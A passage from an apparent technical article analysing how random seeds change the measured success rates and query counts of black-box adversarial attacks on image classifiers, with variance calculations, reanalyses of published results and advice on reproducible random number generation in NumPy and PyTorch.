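2. Pick one entry of the image at random and raise it by a fixed step. (Random.)
3. Keep the change unless it lowers the objective, their loss with its penalty for size. Return to step 2 until the label changes. (Not random.)
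4. Go through the changed entries one by one, using binary search to find the smallest change to each that still keeps the label wrong. (Not random.)

Runs with different seeds ended with different perturbations. For two CIFAR-10 images, Zarzecki and Arabas mapped the mean and standard deviation, across runs, of the change at each pixel. In some regions both were zero or nearly zero, so practically no run changed those pixels. In other regions the standard deviation was clearly above zero, because some runs changed a pixel and others did not. The final value of the objective also varied with the seed for many CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images.

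The number of seeds is unclear. The text gives 1,000 per image, the caption of the pixel maps gives 100, and the caption of the objective-value plot gives both. A hundred runs would be enough to show that the results vary, so the discrepancy matters little for the main finding.

Zarzecki and Arabas conclude that the attack problem has many local optima, arguing that if it had only one, every run of a local search would end at the same perturbation. This would be true of a search that continues until no neighbour is better, but theirs stops as soon as the label changes.

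Suppose a classifier makes a mistake as soon as the changes to two entries add up to 0.2, and a search raises one randomly chosen entry by 0.1 at a time. A quarter of the runs will end at (0.2, 0), a quarter at (0, 0.2) and half at (0.1, 0.1). The refinement in step 4 can't shrink any of these, because any reduction brings back the correct label. The runs end at three different perturbations with two different lengths. But (0.2, 0) is not a local optimum, because moving gradually from there to (0.1, 0.1) steadily shortens the perturbation and keeps the classifier wrong.

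Other features of the search also make its end points poor evidence of local optima:

- It only ever raises entries, although the problem allows lowering them too.
- The refinement checks the label but not the objective.
- A run that takes 300 steps can change at most 300 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 entries, so two runs would mostly change different pixels on any landscape.

(The binary search also rounds its midpoint down to a whole number. That makes sense for pixel values from 0 to 255, but on the paper's scale of 0 to 1 it could only remove a change completely or leave it as it was.)

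The conclusion may still be right, and there is better evidence for it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied the same question with PGD, the white-box gradient attack. They ran it from 100,000 random points around each of five images until the loss stopped rising. The end points were about as far apart as random points within the limit. On the straight line between two end points, the loss was lower in the middle than at the ends, as expected if each end point were on a separate peak.

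Two points separated by a dip along a straight line may still be joined by a curved path with no dip. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) looked for such paths between pairs of images that a network confidently assigned to the same class. The straight line usually crossed a region where the network was much less sure of that class. By slightly moving the worst point on the line, they found a bent path that almost entirely avoided this region. They also joined a real photograph to an adversarial example, although this took more bends. They did not test two adversarial versions of one image within a perturbation limit, so their result is only a reason to be cautious about calling different end points separate optima.

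The success rate depends more on the quality of the optima than on their number. Mądry and colleagues found that the final losses for each image were very similar, with no outliers among the 100,000 starts. If all the optima have about the same loss, either nearly every start will eventually fool the classifier or nearly every start will fail. But Mądry and colleagues used gradients and let every run finish. A black-box attack often runs out of queries while it is still improving, and then the seed matters because some runs improve faster than others.

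### The query budget

The number of queries, T, that an attack needs before it first fools the classifier on a given image varies from seed to seed. In their paper on *COCO*, a platform for comparing optimisers, Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) call T the runtime and point out that a failed run gives only a lower bound on it. If an attack fails after 10,000 queries, the tester knows that T is above 10,000 but not whether it is 10,001 or infinite.

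A run counts an image as a success if T is no larger than the query budget B. The per-image success probability is therefore

p = P(T ≤ B),

where the probability is over seeds. Noori, Valiante and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Analysis for Per-Instance Evaluation of Stochastic Optimizers*, describe any randomised optimiser in this way, with each run on a problem as a coin toss whose odds depend on how long the run may last.

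A tester estimates p by attacking the same image with many seeds and measuring the share of runs that succeed within the budget. *IOHanalyzer* (2020), a program for analysing optimisers, plots this share against the budget. The success-rate curve in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* looks similar, but it shows the share of *images* fooled. If one of those images took 4,000 queries, the image may be hard, or the attack may have been unlucky with an easy one. The histogram of query counts for 1,000 images in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* has a long tail of slow successes, which could also come from hard images or unlucky runs.

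The shape of the distribution of T also matters. *Using Sequential Runtime Distributions for the Parallel Speedup Prediction* (2024) describes runtimes of local search on combinatorial problems that follow exponential, lognormal or shifted exponential distributions. With an exponential distribution, the simplest of the three, the chance of success with the next query stays the same however long the search has run. A shifted exponential adds a minimum runtime, below which no seed succeeds.

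Real attacks may not follow any of these, but the exponential shows how the budget affects p. The table gives p for three hypothetical images.

| Mean queries to success | p with 100 queries | p with 1,000 queries | p with 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

With 1,000 queries, the result for the middle image depends heavily on the seed. With 10,000, the attack is almost certain to succeed on that image, but it succeeds on the hardest image with only about one seed in ten. A larger budget therefore makes the results for some images more predictable and those for others less so. The number of images of each kind in the test set determines whether the overall success rate becomes more or less stable.

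Extra queries don't help a search that is stuck in a local optimum. In the example with two entries, p is 25% with a budget of one query, 50% with two, and still 50% at any larger budget. A tester can use the way p changes with the budget to find out why an attack fails under some seeds. If p keeps rising, the failed runs were slow. If it levels off well below 100%, some of them were probably stuck, and a restart would help more than a longer run.

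### How much the success rate varies between seeds

Once every image has a success probability, the variation of the whole run follows from a short calculation. Take a fixed test set of n images that the classifier initially gets right. Let Xᵢ be 1 if the run fools the classifier on image i and 0 if it doesn't, and let pᵢ be the probability that Xᵢ is 1. The success rate is

S = (1/n) Σ Xᵢ,

and its average over seeds is the mean of the pᵢ.

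Since Xᵢ is always 0 or 1, Xᵢ² is the same as Xᵢ and also has an average of pᵢ. The variance of Xᵢ is the average of its square minus the square of its average, or pᵢ − pᵢ² = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If the attack uses independent random numbers for each image, the variances of the images add up. Dividing a sum by n divides its variance by n², so

Var(S) = (1/n²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

Suppose a test set has 200 images. The attack always succeeds on 100 of them (p = 1), never succeeds on 60 (p = 0), and succeeds half the time on the other 40 (p = 0.5). The average success rate is (100 + 20)/200 = 60%. Only the 40 uncertain images add variance to the number of successes, 0.25 each. The variance of the success rate is therefore 40 × 0.25/200² = 0.00025, and the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points. About 96% of seeds will give a success rate between 57% and 63%.

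The usual binomial formula gives a much larger figure. For a success rate of m = 0.6 on n = 200 images, the standard deviation is √(m(1 − m)/n) = √(0.6 × 0.4/200), or 3.5 percentage points. The formula treats each image as a fresh draw from a large collection in which 60% of attacks succeed, so it includes the variation from picking easier or harder images. That variation is absent when a tester repeats the attack on the same 200 images.

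The variances from the two kinds of luck add up exactly. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) makes the same split for tests of language models, where the total variance is the variance from choosing the questions plus the variance from generating the answers. In the attack example, images correspond to questions and seeds to answers. The variance of the pᵢ is 0.19, so the choice of images contributes 0.19/200 = 0.00095. Adding 0.00025 for the seed gives 0.0012, the square of the binomial figure, and the choice of images accounts for about four-fifths of this total.

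The tester needs the 1.6-point figure to judge whether another seed would change the result on the same images, and the 3.5-point figure to predict the success rate on 200 new images from the same source.

The success rate alone doesn't reveal how much of the variance comes from the seed. These three test sets all have an average success rate of 60%:

| Success probabilities of the 200 images | Standard deviation between seeds |
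|---|---|
| 120 at p = 1, 80 at p = 0 | 0 points |
| 100 at p = 1, 40 at p = 0.5, 60 at p = 0 | 1.6 points |
| All 200 at p = 0.6 | 3.5 points |

The bottom row matches the binomial formula, and no other set of probabilities with the same average gives a larger spread. A reader with only one published run can therefore work out an upper limit on the variation between seeds, as long as the images are independent. At a success rate of 60%, the limit is a standard deviation of 6.9 points for 50 images and 1.5 points for 1,000.

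A single run can't show how far the true figure lies below this ceiling. It records each image as a success or a failure, so using those results as the pᵢ would give a variance of zero. If k of K runs succeed on an image, k(K − k)/(K(K − 1)) is an unbiased estimate of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). For example, three successes in five runs give 3 × 2/(5 × 4) = 0.3.

Combining these estimates over all the images gives a much more stable estimate of the variance than computing it from the K overall success rates. When Wang simulated five runs on 100 questions, each with an even chance of success, the variance estimated from the five overall scores was itself about 500 times as variable as the one estimated question by question from the 500 individual results.

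### Results near 0% and 100%

If an attack succeeds on almost every image under every seed, nearly all the pᵢ are close to 1, so p(1 − p) is close to zero. It is also close to zero when the attack almost always fails. For 200 images, the standard deviation is at most 3.5 points at a success rate of 50%, but at most 0.7 points at 99%. A very stable success rate may therefore just mean that the test is too easy or too hard for the seed to matter.

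A small variation in percentage points can still be large compared with the rate itself. Noori and colleagues show that as a probability approaches zero, the uncertainty about it shrinks more slowly than the probability does. In one of the tests described earlier, Square Attack failed on three of 1,000 images (0.3%). If three is also the average over seeds, the standard deviation could be as high as 1.7 images. Another seed might then give one failure or five, so a rival attack with twice as many failures would not necessarily be worse.

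The number of queries varies between runs even when every attack succeeds. Ilie and colleagues ran EvoBA ten times on 200 CIFAR-10 images and fooled the classifier on every image each time, but the average query count per run had a mean of 178 and a standard deviation of 4.9. Averaging over 200 images hides most of the variation. If the images are independent, the standard deviation for a typical single image is √200 times as large, or about 69 queries. An exponential distribution with the same mean would have a standard deviation of 178, so EvoBA's query counts seem to vary much less than exponentially distributed ones would.

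A few slow images can account for much of the variation in the average. Suppose the query count for one image in a set of 200 follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 5,000, and every run eventually succeeds on it. This image alone gives the average a standard deviation of 25 queries (5,000/200), five times EvoBA's figure for its whole test set.

A lucky seed can make an attack look less efficient when queries are averaged only over the images it fools. Suppose a run fools 120 of 200 images, with an average of 300 queries on those 120. Another seed gives the same results, except that the attack also fools one more image after 9,000 queries. The success rate rises from 60% to 60.5%, but the average over successes rises from 300 to 372 queries.

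### When images succeed or fail together

The variance formula assumes that success on one image does not change the chance of success on another. Using one seed for the whole test set does not break this assumption, because a good random number generator that is seeded once and not reset between images gives each image a different stretch of numbers, and these behave as if they were independent.

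The assumption fails if the attack builds one perturbation and adds it to every image. A lucky seed then helps on many images at once. The variance gets an extra term for every pair of images:

Var(S) = (1/n²) [Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + 2 Σ Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ)],

where the second sum runs over all pairs and the covariance is positive if the two images tend to succeed together. In the example with 200 images, suppose the 40 uncertain ones always succeed or fail as a group. The success rate is then either 50% or 70%, and the standard deviation is 10 points instead of 1.6. Even a weak link matters, because 40 images form 780 pairs. A correlation of 0.1 between each pair raises the standard deviation to 3.5 points.

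*Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) provides a real example, though it uses a transfer attack instead of an evolutionary one. It trains a single network to produce the perturbations for all images, so the training seed affects all of them. On a collection of aircraft photographs, the classifier's accuracy after the attack ranged from 57.4% to 62.0% between seeds, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the test used all 3,333 images in the collection's standard test set, the standard deviation would have been at most 0.85 points had the results for each image varied independently. Retraining the classifier under attack with a new seed would also make the results for different images depend on each other, which is why Wang excludes training seeds from the formula.

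Ordinary attack software can also share random numbers between images. The Python library torchattacks processes images in batches. In its L∞ version of Square Attack, each image in a batch gets its own starting stripes, but at each later step, every image that the model still classifies correctly gets the same square, in the same position and with the same colour signs. The library also resets the random generator each time a user calls the attack, by default to seed 0. If a user attacks 1,000 images in ten batches of 100, all ten batches therefore get the same sets of stripes and the same sequence of squares.

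The code alone doesn't show how much this changes the variance. A square that helps on one image may do nothing on another, so the correlation could be close to zero. To find out, a tester can run the attack with many seeds and compare the variance of the overall success rate with the formula's value for independent images. If the measured variance is clearly larger, attacks on different images tend to succeed or fail together.

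## How large the variation between runs has been in experiments

Most papers on black-box attacks report one run per setting, so only a handful of experiments directly measure how much the seed changes the result. The best data come from Square Attack and other searches that keep a single candidate. Very few papers report the spread across seeds for population-based attacks that fool only some of the images.

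### Square Attack with ten seeds

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack ten times in each of four settings, with 1,000 images and a new seed for every run. They attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a digit classifier adversarially trained against L∞ perturbations. The table gives means and standard deviations over the ten runs.

| Target | Perturbation limit | Main result | Mean queries | Median queries |
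|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | L∞, 0.05 | Failure rate 0.0% ± 0.0 | 72 ± 2 | 11 ± 1 |
| ResNet-50 | L2, 5 | Failure rate 0.6% ± 0.1 | 638 ± 12 | 163 ± 8 |
| Robust digit classifier | L∞, 0.3 | Robust accuracy 87.0% ± 0.1 | 299 ± 47 | 52 ± 7 |
| Robust digit classifier | L2, 2 | Robust accuracy 16.0% ± 1.4 | 1,454 ± 71 | 742 ± 78 |

They conclude that the attack is stable, because these standard deviations are much smaller than the gaps between Square Attack and its rivals. The gaps are that large in most of their comparisons. On ResNet-50 under the L∞ limit, the next fastest attack averaged 129 queries. On the digit classifier under the L2 limit, the strongest rival left a robust accuracy of 59.8%.

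The claim doesn't hold for the digit classifier under the L∞ limit. There the best white-box result was 88.13% and Square Attack's was 88.25%, a gap of 0.12 points, which is about the size of the standard deviation. (Square Attack got 88.25% with fifty restarts on 10,000 images, so that figure probably varies less than a single run on 1,000.)

The choice of images also matters. Robust accuracy was 88.25% after fifty restarts on the smaller set but 87.0% after a single run on 1,000 images, even though more restarts should lower it. The smaller set must have contained easier images, and this made over ten times as much difference as the seed typically did.

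A standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on 1,000 images equals one image. Four images on which the attack had a 50% chance of success would be enough to produce it, so the outcomes on nearly all the other images must have been the same under every seed.

The L2 result on the digit classifier is very different. For a robust accuracy of 16% on 1,000 independent images, the variance formula gives a maximum standard deviation of 1.2 points, but the measured value is 1.4. The excess may be chance, since a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is only accurate to within about a quarter. But even a value just below 1.2 would mean that success depended on the seed for almost every image, which seems unlikely. Perhaps the attacks on different images shared random numbers, as they do in the torchattacks library. The variance of each image's results over the ten runs would help settle this.

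The mean query count varied most on the digit classifier under the L∞ limit, by 16% of its value, compared with 3% on ResNet-50. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that a lucky start or a lucky square matters more when the classifier is harder to fool. The digit mean also covers far fewer images, since the attack fooled at most about 130 of the 1,000 digits, and this explains part of the difference. One extra success after 6,000 queries would raise the mean by about 44 queries, nearly one standard deviation, but would change robust accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

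The ten-seed test covers untargeted attacks on two networks, with one perturbation limit per norm. It leaves out the setting in which Square Attack did worst, a targeted L2 attack on Inception v3 with 200 images. Square Attack failed on 33.5% of the images, SimBA on 25.5% and Bandits, an attack that estimates gradients, on 24.5%. At a failure rate of about 25%, differences between seeds could produce a standard deviation of up to 3 percentage points. SimBA failed on only two more images than Bandits, so another pair of runs could easily reverse their order.

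### EvoBA's ten runs

Ilie and colleagues report every run of their ten-seed test of EvoBA on 200 CIFAR-10 images. The attack fooled the classifier on every image in every run, but the average number of queries ranged from 170.95 to 186.1. Someone who ran the attack only once could therefore have published an average up to 9% higher with one seed than with another. The average number of changed entries ranged from 16.89 to 18.43.

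The published mean is 178.285 queries, with a standard deviation of 4.871, but the ten listed values average 178.785. Both published figures would be exactly right if the eighth run averaged 179.5 queries instead of the listed 184.5, so the table probably has a misprint.

In Ilie and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 comparison, EvoBA averaged 178.6 queries and SimBA 206.5, a gap nearly six times EvoBA's standard deviation over seeds. But they attacked 2,000 images with EvoBA and only 50 with SimBA, and they did not repeat the SimBA run, so they can't rule out that SimBA had harder images or an unlucky run.

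Readers can learn very little about the effect of the seed from the 100% success rate in every run. If an image takes 40 queries with one seed and 400 with another, it counts as a success both times, because the budget was 2,000. With a budget of 200, the second attempt would fail. Ten runs on 200 images gave 2,000 successful attacks, which is good evidence that failures are rare at the full budget (on average, probably below 0.15%) but no evidence that the success rate would be stable at a smaller one. Ilie and colleagues could have worked out the success rate at any smaller budget from the same ten runs, since they needed each attack's query count to compute the averages.

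Square Attack's failure rate of 0.0% ± 0.0 on ResNet-50 has the same limitation.

### Attacks that fool only some of the images

*Sparse-RS* (2020) has the most useful data on partial success. It describes a family of random-search attacks, some of which change a small square patch of the image by any amount. These patch attacks keep one candidate and alternate between moving the patch and changing its colours. One version, Sparse-RS + SA, changes the colours with Square Attack's updates. Another, Patch-RS, starts from randomly placed coloured squares and finishes by adjusting single colour channels.

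The tests used 500 ImageNet images and five seeds. Untargeted attacks had a 20-by-20-pixel patch and 10,000 queries, and targeted attacks had a 40-by-40-pixel patch and 50,000 queries. The last column estimates how often comparing one run of each attack would rank the attacks in the wrong order, assuming that success rates follow a normal distribution.

| Test | Patch-RS: success | Sparse-RS + SA: success | Chance of the wrong order |
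|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, untargeted | 87.8% ± 0.7 | 85.6% ± 1.1 | 5% |
| ResNet, untargeted | 79.5% ± 1.4 | 78.5% ± 1.0 | 28% |
| VGG, targeted | 72.7% ± 0.9 | 70.9% ± 1.2 | 12% |
| ResNet, targeted | 55.6% ± 1.5 | 53.7% ± 0.9 | 14% |

Patch-RS has the higher average in all four tests, so it is probably the better attack. But in the untargeted test on ResNet, the other attack would have scored higher in more than a quarter of single-run comparisons.

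The standard deviations of Patch-RS's success rates across seeds are about 45% to 80% of the maximum possible if the outcomes for the 500 images are independent. In the targeted test on ResNet, the success rate varied as much as it would if 225 of the images each had a 50% chance of success and the outcomes for the rest were fixed. Five seeds give only a rough estimate, and some of the variation may come from the target classes, which were also random. Still, the seed clearly affected far more images here than in Square Attack's L∞ test on the digit classifier.

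The spread can be larger when a single patch has to work on many images, because the attack then tends to succeed or fail on many of them together. *Sparse-RS* also tests "universal" patches, which are meant to make a VGG network classify any image as a chosen class. Over three seeds, the success rate was 72.9% ± 3.6 for Sparse-RS + SA and 70.8% ± 1.3 for Patch-RS. The 2.1-point gap is too small to show which version is better with only three seeds.

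A query-based attack that is not evolutionary gives spreads of a similar size. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) edit pictures with a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in steps. During the last few steps, the attack queries the classifier with small random changes and moves the image towards a wrong class. They ran four versions of the attack with three seeds each on 1,000 images and eleven networks. Across seeds, the standard deviation of the accuracy after the attack was at most 1.2 points for any one network and 0.3 points for the average over all eleven.

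The average varies less between runs than results on single networks typically do, because good and bad luck on different networks partly cancel out. In the basic version with 360 queries, the typical standard deviation for one network was about 0.7 points. Dividing that by the square root of 11, the number of networks, gives about 0.2, which matches what Chen and colleagues measured for the average.

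In Chen and colleagues' results for ResNet-50, the ranking of two versions of the attack reversed when accuracy was averaged over three seeds. One version steers the picture towards the class that the network ranks second, and the other searches for a small change to the diffusion model's text prompt. The prompt search looked stronger in the main results, where accuracy after the attack was 14.4% with steering and 13.5% with the prompt search. Over the three seeds, the averages were 13.7% with steering and 14.5% with the prompt search. Chen and colleagues conclude that the differences between their settings exceed the variation between seeds, which is true of the averages over eleven networks but not of this comparison.

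### Evolutionary attacks with many runs but no published spread

Several evolutionary studies made enough runs to measure the variation between them but did not report it. Duwe and colleagues averaged the results of DACES over ten seeds without giving the spread. Bartlett and colleagues came closer to doing so. They ran Pixel-MOO ten times per image and found that it sometimes failed on 10 of the 50 images. If each of those ten images had a 50% chance of success, the overall success rate would have a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points, and any other probabilities would make it smaller.

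*Evaluating the Robustness of Deep-Learning Algorithm-Selection Models by Evolving Adversarial Instances* (2024) describes an evolutionary attack on neural networks that choose which algorithm should solve a given problem. The attack was run ten times on each problem and counted as successful if at least one run worked. On this measure, it succeeded on about 33% of 875 problems in one collection and 56% of 51 in another. In the first collection, the success rate of a single run could be anywhere from 3.3%, if only one run in ten worked on each successfully attacked problem, to 33%, if all ten did.

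Zarzecki and Arabas made the most runs. They describe 100 independent runs per image, which should have been enough to estimate each image's success probability very accurately. They compared seven optimisers: a genetic algorithm, four versions of differential evolution, the Grey Wolf Optimizer (another population-based method) and INFO. All seven used a population of 500 and a software library's default settings.

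Zarzecki and Arabas's tables give no spread for the success rates. Every rate is a multiple of 1/77 on CIFAR-10 or 1/20 on ImageNet. For example, 2.60% is 2/77 and 28.57% is 22/77. If all 100 runs on each of the 77 images had counted separately, the rate could have moved in steps of 1/7,700. Each image apparently counted once, as a success or a failure, but Zarzecki and Arabas don't explain how they turned 100 runs into one result. The rates could describe the best of 100 runs, if a single success was enough, or only one run per image.

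It is also unclear how much of the success came from evolution. Without the size penalty (α = 0), 34 combinations of optimiser, image collection and perturbation limit had successes, and in 33 of them every first success came at step 1.

The size of the perturbations suggests that many of these successes were random starting noise. Noise drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1 has a root-mean-square size of 0.058. On CIFAR-10 with that limit, the successful perturbations averaged almost the same, 0.057 for the genetic algorithm and 0.056 for INFO.

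The success rate of the genetic algorithm's first step gives a baseline for judging the search. On CIFAR-10, that step fooled the classifier on 25% of the images with a limit of 0.1 and on 57% with a limit of 0.2. With a small size penalty (α = 0.1), the algorithm's success rates rose to 61% and 97%, and successes took 11 and 4 steps on average. Evolution therefore seems to have added 36 and 40 percentage points. INFO stayed at 26% and 53% with the same penalty, so its search added nothing to the success rate.

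INFO's results at different values of α also happen to indicate how much its success depends on chance. They are close to repeated runs of one test, because the starting noise doesn't depend on α and nearly all of INFO's successes came at step 1. With a limit of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, INFO fooled the classifier on 20, 20, 18, 19 and 16 of the 77 images as α rose from 0 to 100. The success rate varied by 5 percentage points, although α may have had some influence on the first step.

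Some differences between the optimisers are far too large to be explained by this kind of luck. With α = 1 and the same limit, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 63 of the 77 images and ordinary differential evolution on 38. On ImageNet, the two were often one or two images apart out of 20. With α = 0.1 and a limit of 0.1, for example, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 18 and differential evolution on 16. Twenty images are too few to support much of a ranking, although Zarzecki and Arabas write that the ranking of the methods is stable across the two collections.

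The plus-or-minus figure in a paper sometimes measures variation between test cases rather than between seeds. *MoCo-EA* joins pairs of adversarial perturbations by curves and reports the share of points on each curve that still fool the classifier. In one CIFAR-10 test of 25 pairs, the share that worked on both images of a pair was 62.3% ± 46.6. The standard deviation appears to describe the differences between pairs. It is close to the largest possible for a percentage with that average, so on most curves either nearly all the points worked or nearly none did. It does not show how much the average would change in a second run.

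### Retraining the target

In all the tests above, the target network stayed the same while the attack's random numbers changed. The target also has a seed, which sets its initial weights and the order of its training images. Two networks trained with different seeds can have almost the same accuracy on normal images but very different robustness.

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on handwritten digits, changing only the seed. They then ran a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no perturbation within a given limit can change the network's label. The certified robustness of a network is the share of images for which the proof succeeds. Their results over the ten networks, with 100 test images each, were:

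| L∞ limit | Certified robustness: mean | Certified robustness: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The networks' ordinary accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points. The gap between the most and least robust networks reached 83 points. (Le and Cao give the largest standard deviation as 28.9 in their results and 28.8 elsewhere.)

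If the results for the 100 images had varied independently, the standard deviation would have been at most 5 points. The actual standard deviation was almost six times as large because the results for all the images depended on the same trained network. When Le and Cao split the images into two halves, networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with a correlation of at least 96.6%.

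The variation was much smaller in networks that detect frost in photographs of Mars. The standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points at five of the six limits tested and 11.8 points at the sixth. At those five limits, chance variation across 100 independent images could account for most of the spread, and the correlation between the two halves fell as low as 31.1%.

The digit result is an extreme case, partly because of how Le and Cao set up the test. They chose limits around the point where certification changes from usually succeeding to usually failing, so a small difference between two networks could change the result for many images. They stopped training each network once it reached 99.4% accuracy, so some may have trained longer than others. The verifier had five minutes per image, so a network could score low because it was hard to analyse, even if no adversarial example existed.

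The 28.9 points can't be compared directly with the standard deviations of up to 1.5 points for attacks on individual images, because Le and Cao measured proofs on retrained networks, while the attack studies measured successful attacks on fixed ones. A direct comparison would require running the attack with several seeds on each of several trained copies of the same network.

Le and Cao also surveyed eleven papers that claim improvements in certified robustness of 2 to 10 points without giving confidence intervals. They call such gains unconvincing because the variation between their own networks was larger. This conclusion is too strong, because they trained their small networks in the ordinary way, while many of the surveyed papers use training methods designed to make certification easier. The variation between seeds could be much smaller with those methods, but the papers don't report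 the figures needed to check this.

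## Seeds and repeating a run exactly

A fixed seed lets a tester repeat one sequence of random numbers, but that sequence may be unusually lucky or unlucky. A tester who fixed the luckiest of the ten seeds in the EvoBA test would get the same low query count every time, but these repeats would not show how many queries the attack needs with other seeds.

Exact repetition is still useful for checking a published figure, finding a fault in the code or studying one failed attack, but it requires more than the seed. The *Compatibility Policy* of NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python, guarantees the same random numbers only if the program uses the same type of generator, the same seed and the same calls in the same order, with the same build of NumPy, in the same environment and on the same machine. Repeating an attack also requires the classifier to return the same outputs.

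### Several generators in one program

An attack written in Python may use the random number generators of Python itself, NumPy, and PyTorch (a library for running neural networks). PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018) gives a separate command for seeding each one. If an attack draws its population with NumPy and the tester seeds only PyTorch, the population will differ in every run. Programs can also create independent NumPy generators, which need their own seeds.

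A program can also set the seed too late. In a targeted Square Attack, torchattacks chooses the target classes before it applies the attack's seed, so if it chooses them at random, that seed doesn't determine them. If the user doesn't set a seed, the library takes one from the computer's clock and doesn't print it.

A classifier with a randomised defence may share a random number generator with the attack. Each query then draws numbers that the search would otherwise have used, so changing the defence also changes the search.

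### How one image can affect the next

Suppose an attack works through two images, using one random number generator for both. Each image has two entries, and each query changes both, choosing the sign of each change at random. The attack makes at most three queries per image and stops querying an image once it succeeds.

The toy generator from the first section (multiply by 5, add 3, keep the remainder after division by 16) gives 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3 from seed 1. If numbers above 7 become + and the rest become −, the first five pairs are (+, +), (+, −), (+, +), (+, +) and (−, −).

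Only (−, −) fools the classifier on image 2. On image 1, (+, +) fools the original classifier. After an update, only (+, −) fools it on image 1, and its scores for image 2 do not change.

| Classifier | Queries used on image 1 | Signs tried on image 2 | Result on image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | (+, −), (+, +), (+, +) | Not fooled |
| Updated | 2 | (+, +), (+, +), (−, −) | Fooled on the third query |

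The attack on image 1 took one more query, which shifted the random numbers for image 2. A tester might wrongly conclude that the update made the classifier less robust on image 2.

The problem disappears if each image has its own stream of random numbers. If seed 2 is reserved for image 2, the attack on that image always tries (+, −) and then (−, −). It succeeds on the second query with both classifiers, whatever happens on image 1.

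The same shift occurs in real software, such as the L2 version of Square Attack in torchattacks. Each step draws five random numbers for the whole batch, plus three colour signs for each image not yet fooled. With two colour images left, a step draws 11 numbers. Once the attack fools one of them, a step draws eight, so later squares land in different places on the other image.

The library's L∞ version draws five random numbers per step however many images remain, but its results depend on the batch size because it first draws 96 random signs for the stripes on each CIFAR-10 image. With 50 correctly classified images in the batch, the first square is drawn starting from the 4,801st random number, and with 100 it is drawn starting from the 9,601st. Changing the order of the images also changes the stripes they get.

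### A separate stream for each image and run

NumPy's *Parallel Random Number Generation* describes a way to create separate random streams from a list of whole numbers. For an attack, the list could contain the image number, the run number and one root seed for the whole experiment. NumPy scrambles the list, and changing one bit of it changes about half the bits of the result. Image 17 in run 3 therefore gets a stream unrelated to those of image 18 in the same run and image 17 in run 4.

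The chance that any two of n streams coincide is about n²/2¹²⁸. For ten runs on 1,000 images, this is about 3 in 10³¹.

Adding the root seed and the restart number together instead of listing them is unsafe, because separate runs can then reuse the same seeds. Suppose a program makes ten restarts on an image, numbered 0 to 9. With a root seed of 100, it uses seeds 100 to 109. If the tester then repeats the experiment with a root seed of 101, the program uses seeds 101 to 110, so the twenty restarts contain only eleven different attempts.

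NumPy can also produce a sequence of "child" seeds from the root seed. If the program assigns them to images in order, removing one image changes the seeds of all the images after it. Numbering the images by their position in the original collection avoids this.

Separate streams also make parallel work easier to repeat. If several threads, parts of a program that run at the same time, share one generator, the order in which they draw numbers can change with the computer's workload. Kern (2018), in *NEP 19 — Random number generator policy*, recommends creating a generator with a known seed and passing it to the functions that need it. With one generator per image, each image gets the same random numbers regardless of which thread handles it or when.

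The code that loads the images may need seeds too. PyTorch can prepare images in several parallel processes, and the tester has to seed the Python and NumPy generators in each one. If the code crops or flips images at random, the attack may start from a different picture when these generators are not seeded.

### The same random numbers but different scores

Even with identical random numbers, a classifier may give an image slightly different scores in two runs. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021) explains that single-precision numbers hold about seven decimal digits, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0 in single precision, because the 1 is lost to rounding, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1.

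A graphics processor (GPU) performs many operations at once, and their order can vary between runs. PyTorch's documentation for *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms* lists convolutions, the main operation in many image classifiers, as normally nondeterministic on Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia's cuDNN library can also time several convolution algorithms and use the fastest, and small differences in timing may change which one it uses in the next run.

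A tester can turn off the timing test and tell PyTorch to use deterministic algorithms. Both settings are necessary because an algorithm may be non-deterministic even if the library always chooses the same one. If an operation has no deterministic version, the program stops with an error. Deterministic operations are often slower, and according to PyTorch's documentation, requiring them is not always enough by itself to make a run repeatable.

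The batch size can also affect the scores, even with separate random streams, because PyTorch doesn't guarantee exactly the same result for an image in a batch as for the same image alone. Moving to a newer GPU may change the scores slightly too, because on Nvidia's Ampere and later models, PyTorch's convolutions by default use a format that keeps only about three decimal digits of each input.

These differences matter when an attack compares two candidates with nearly equal scores. Suppose Square Attack's best margin so far is 0.2500000 and the exact margin of a new candidate is 0.2499999. The attack should keep the new candidate, but a rounding error of 0.0000002 would make it look worse. If one run keeps the candidate and another rejects it, the two runs can follow completely different paths afterwards. NES is also sensitive to rounding because it subtracts nearly equal losses. In the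 earlier example, the two losses differed by 0.0006, so an error of 0.0001 in one of them would change the estimated slope by a sixth.

PyTorch's documentation lists the causes of such differences but gives no estimate of how often they would change the outcome of an attack. A tester can check for changes by running the same seed twice and comparing the query counts image by image. If any counts differ, something other than the seed is affecting the run.

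### Library updates and remote classifiers

A new version of a library can change the random numbers that a given seed produces. NumPy allows such changes in its regular releases, for example to add a faster way of drawing Gaussian numbers. An evolution strategy would then start from different candidates, even with the same code and seed.

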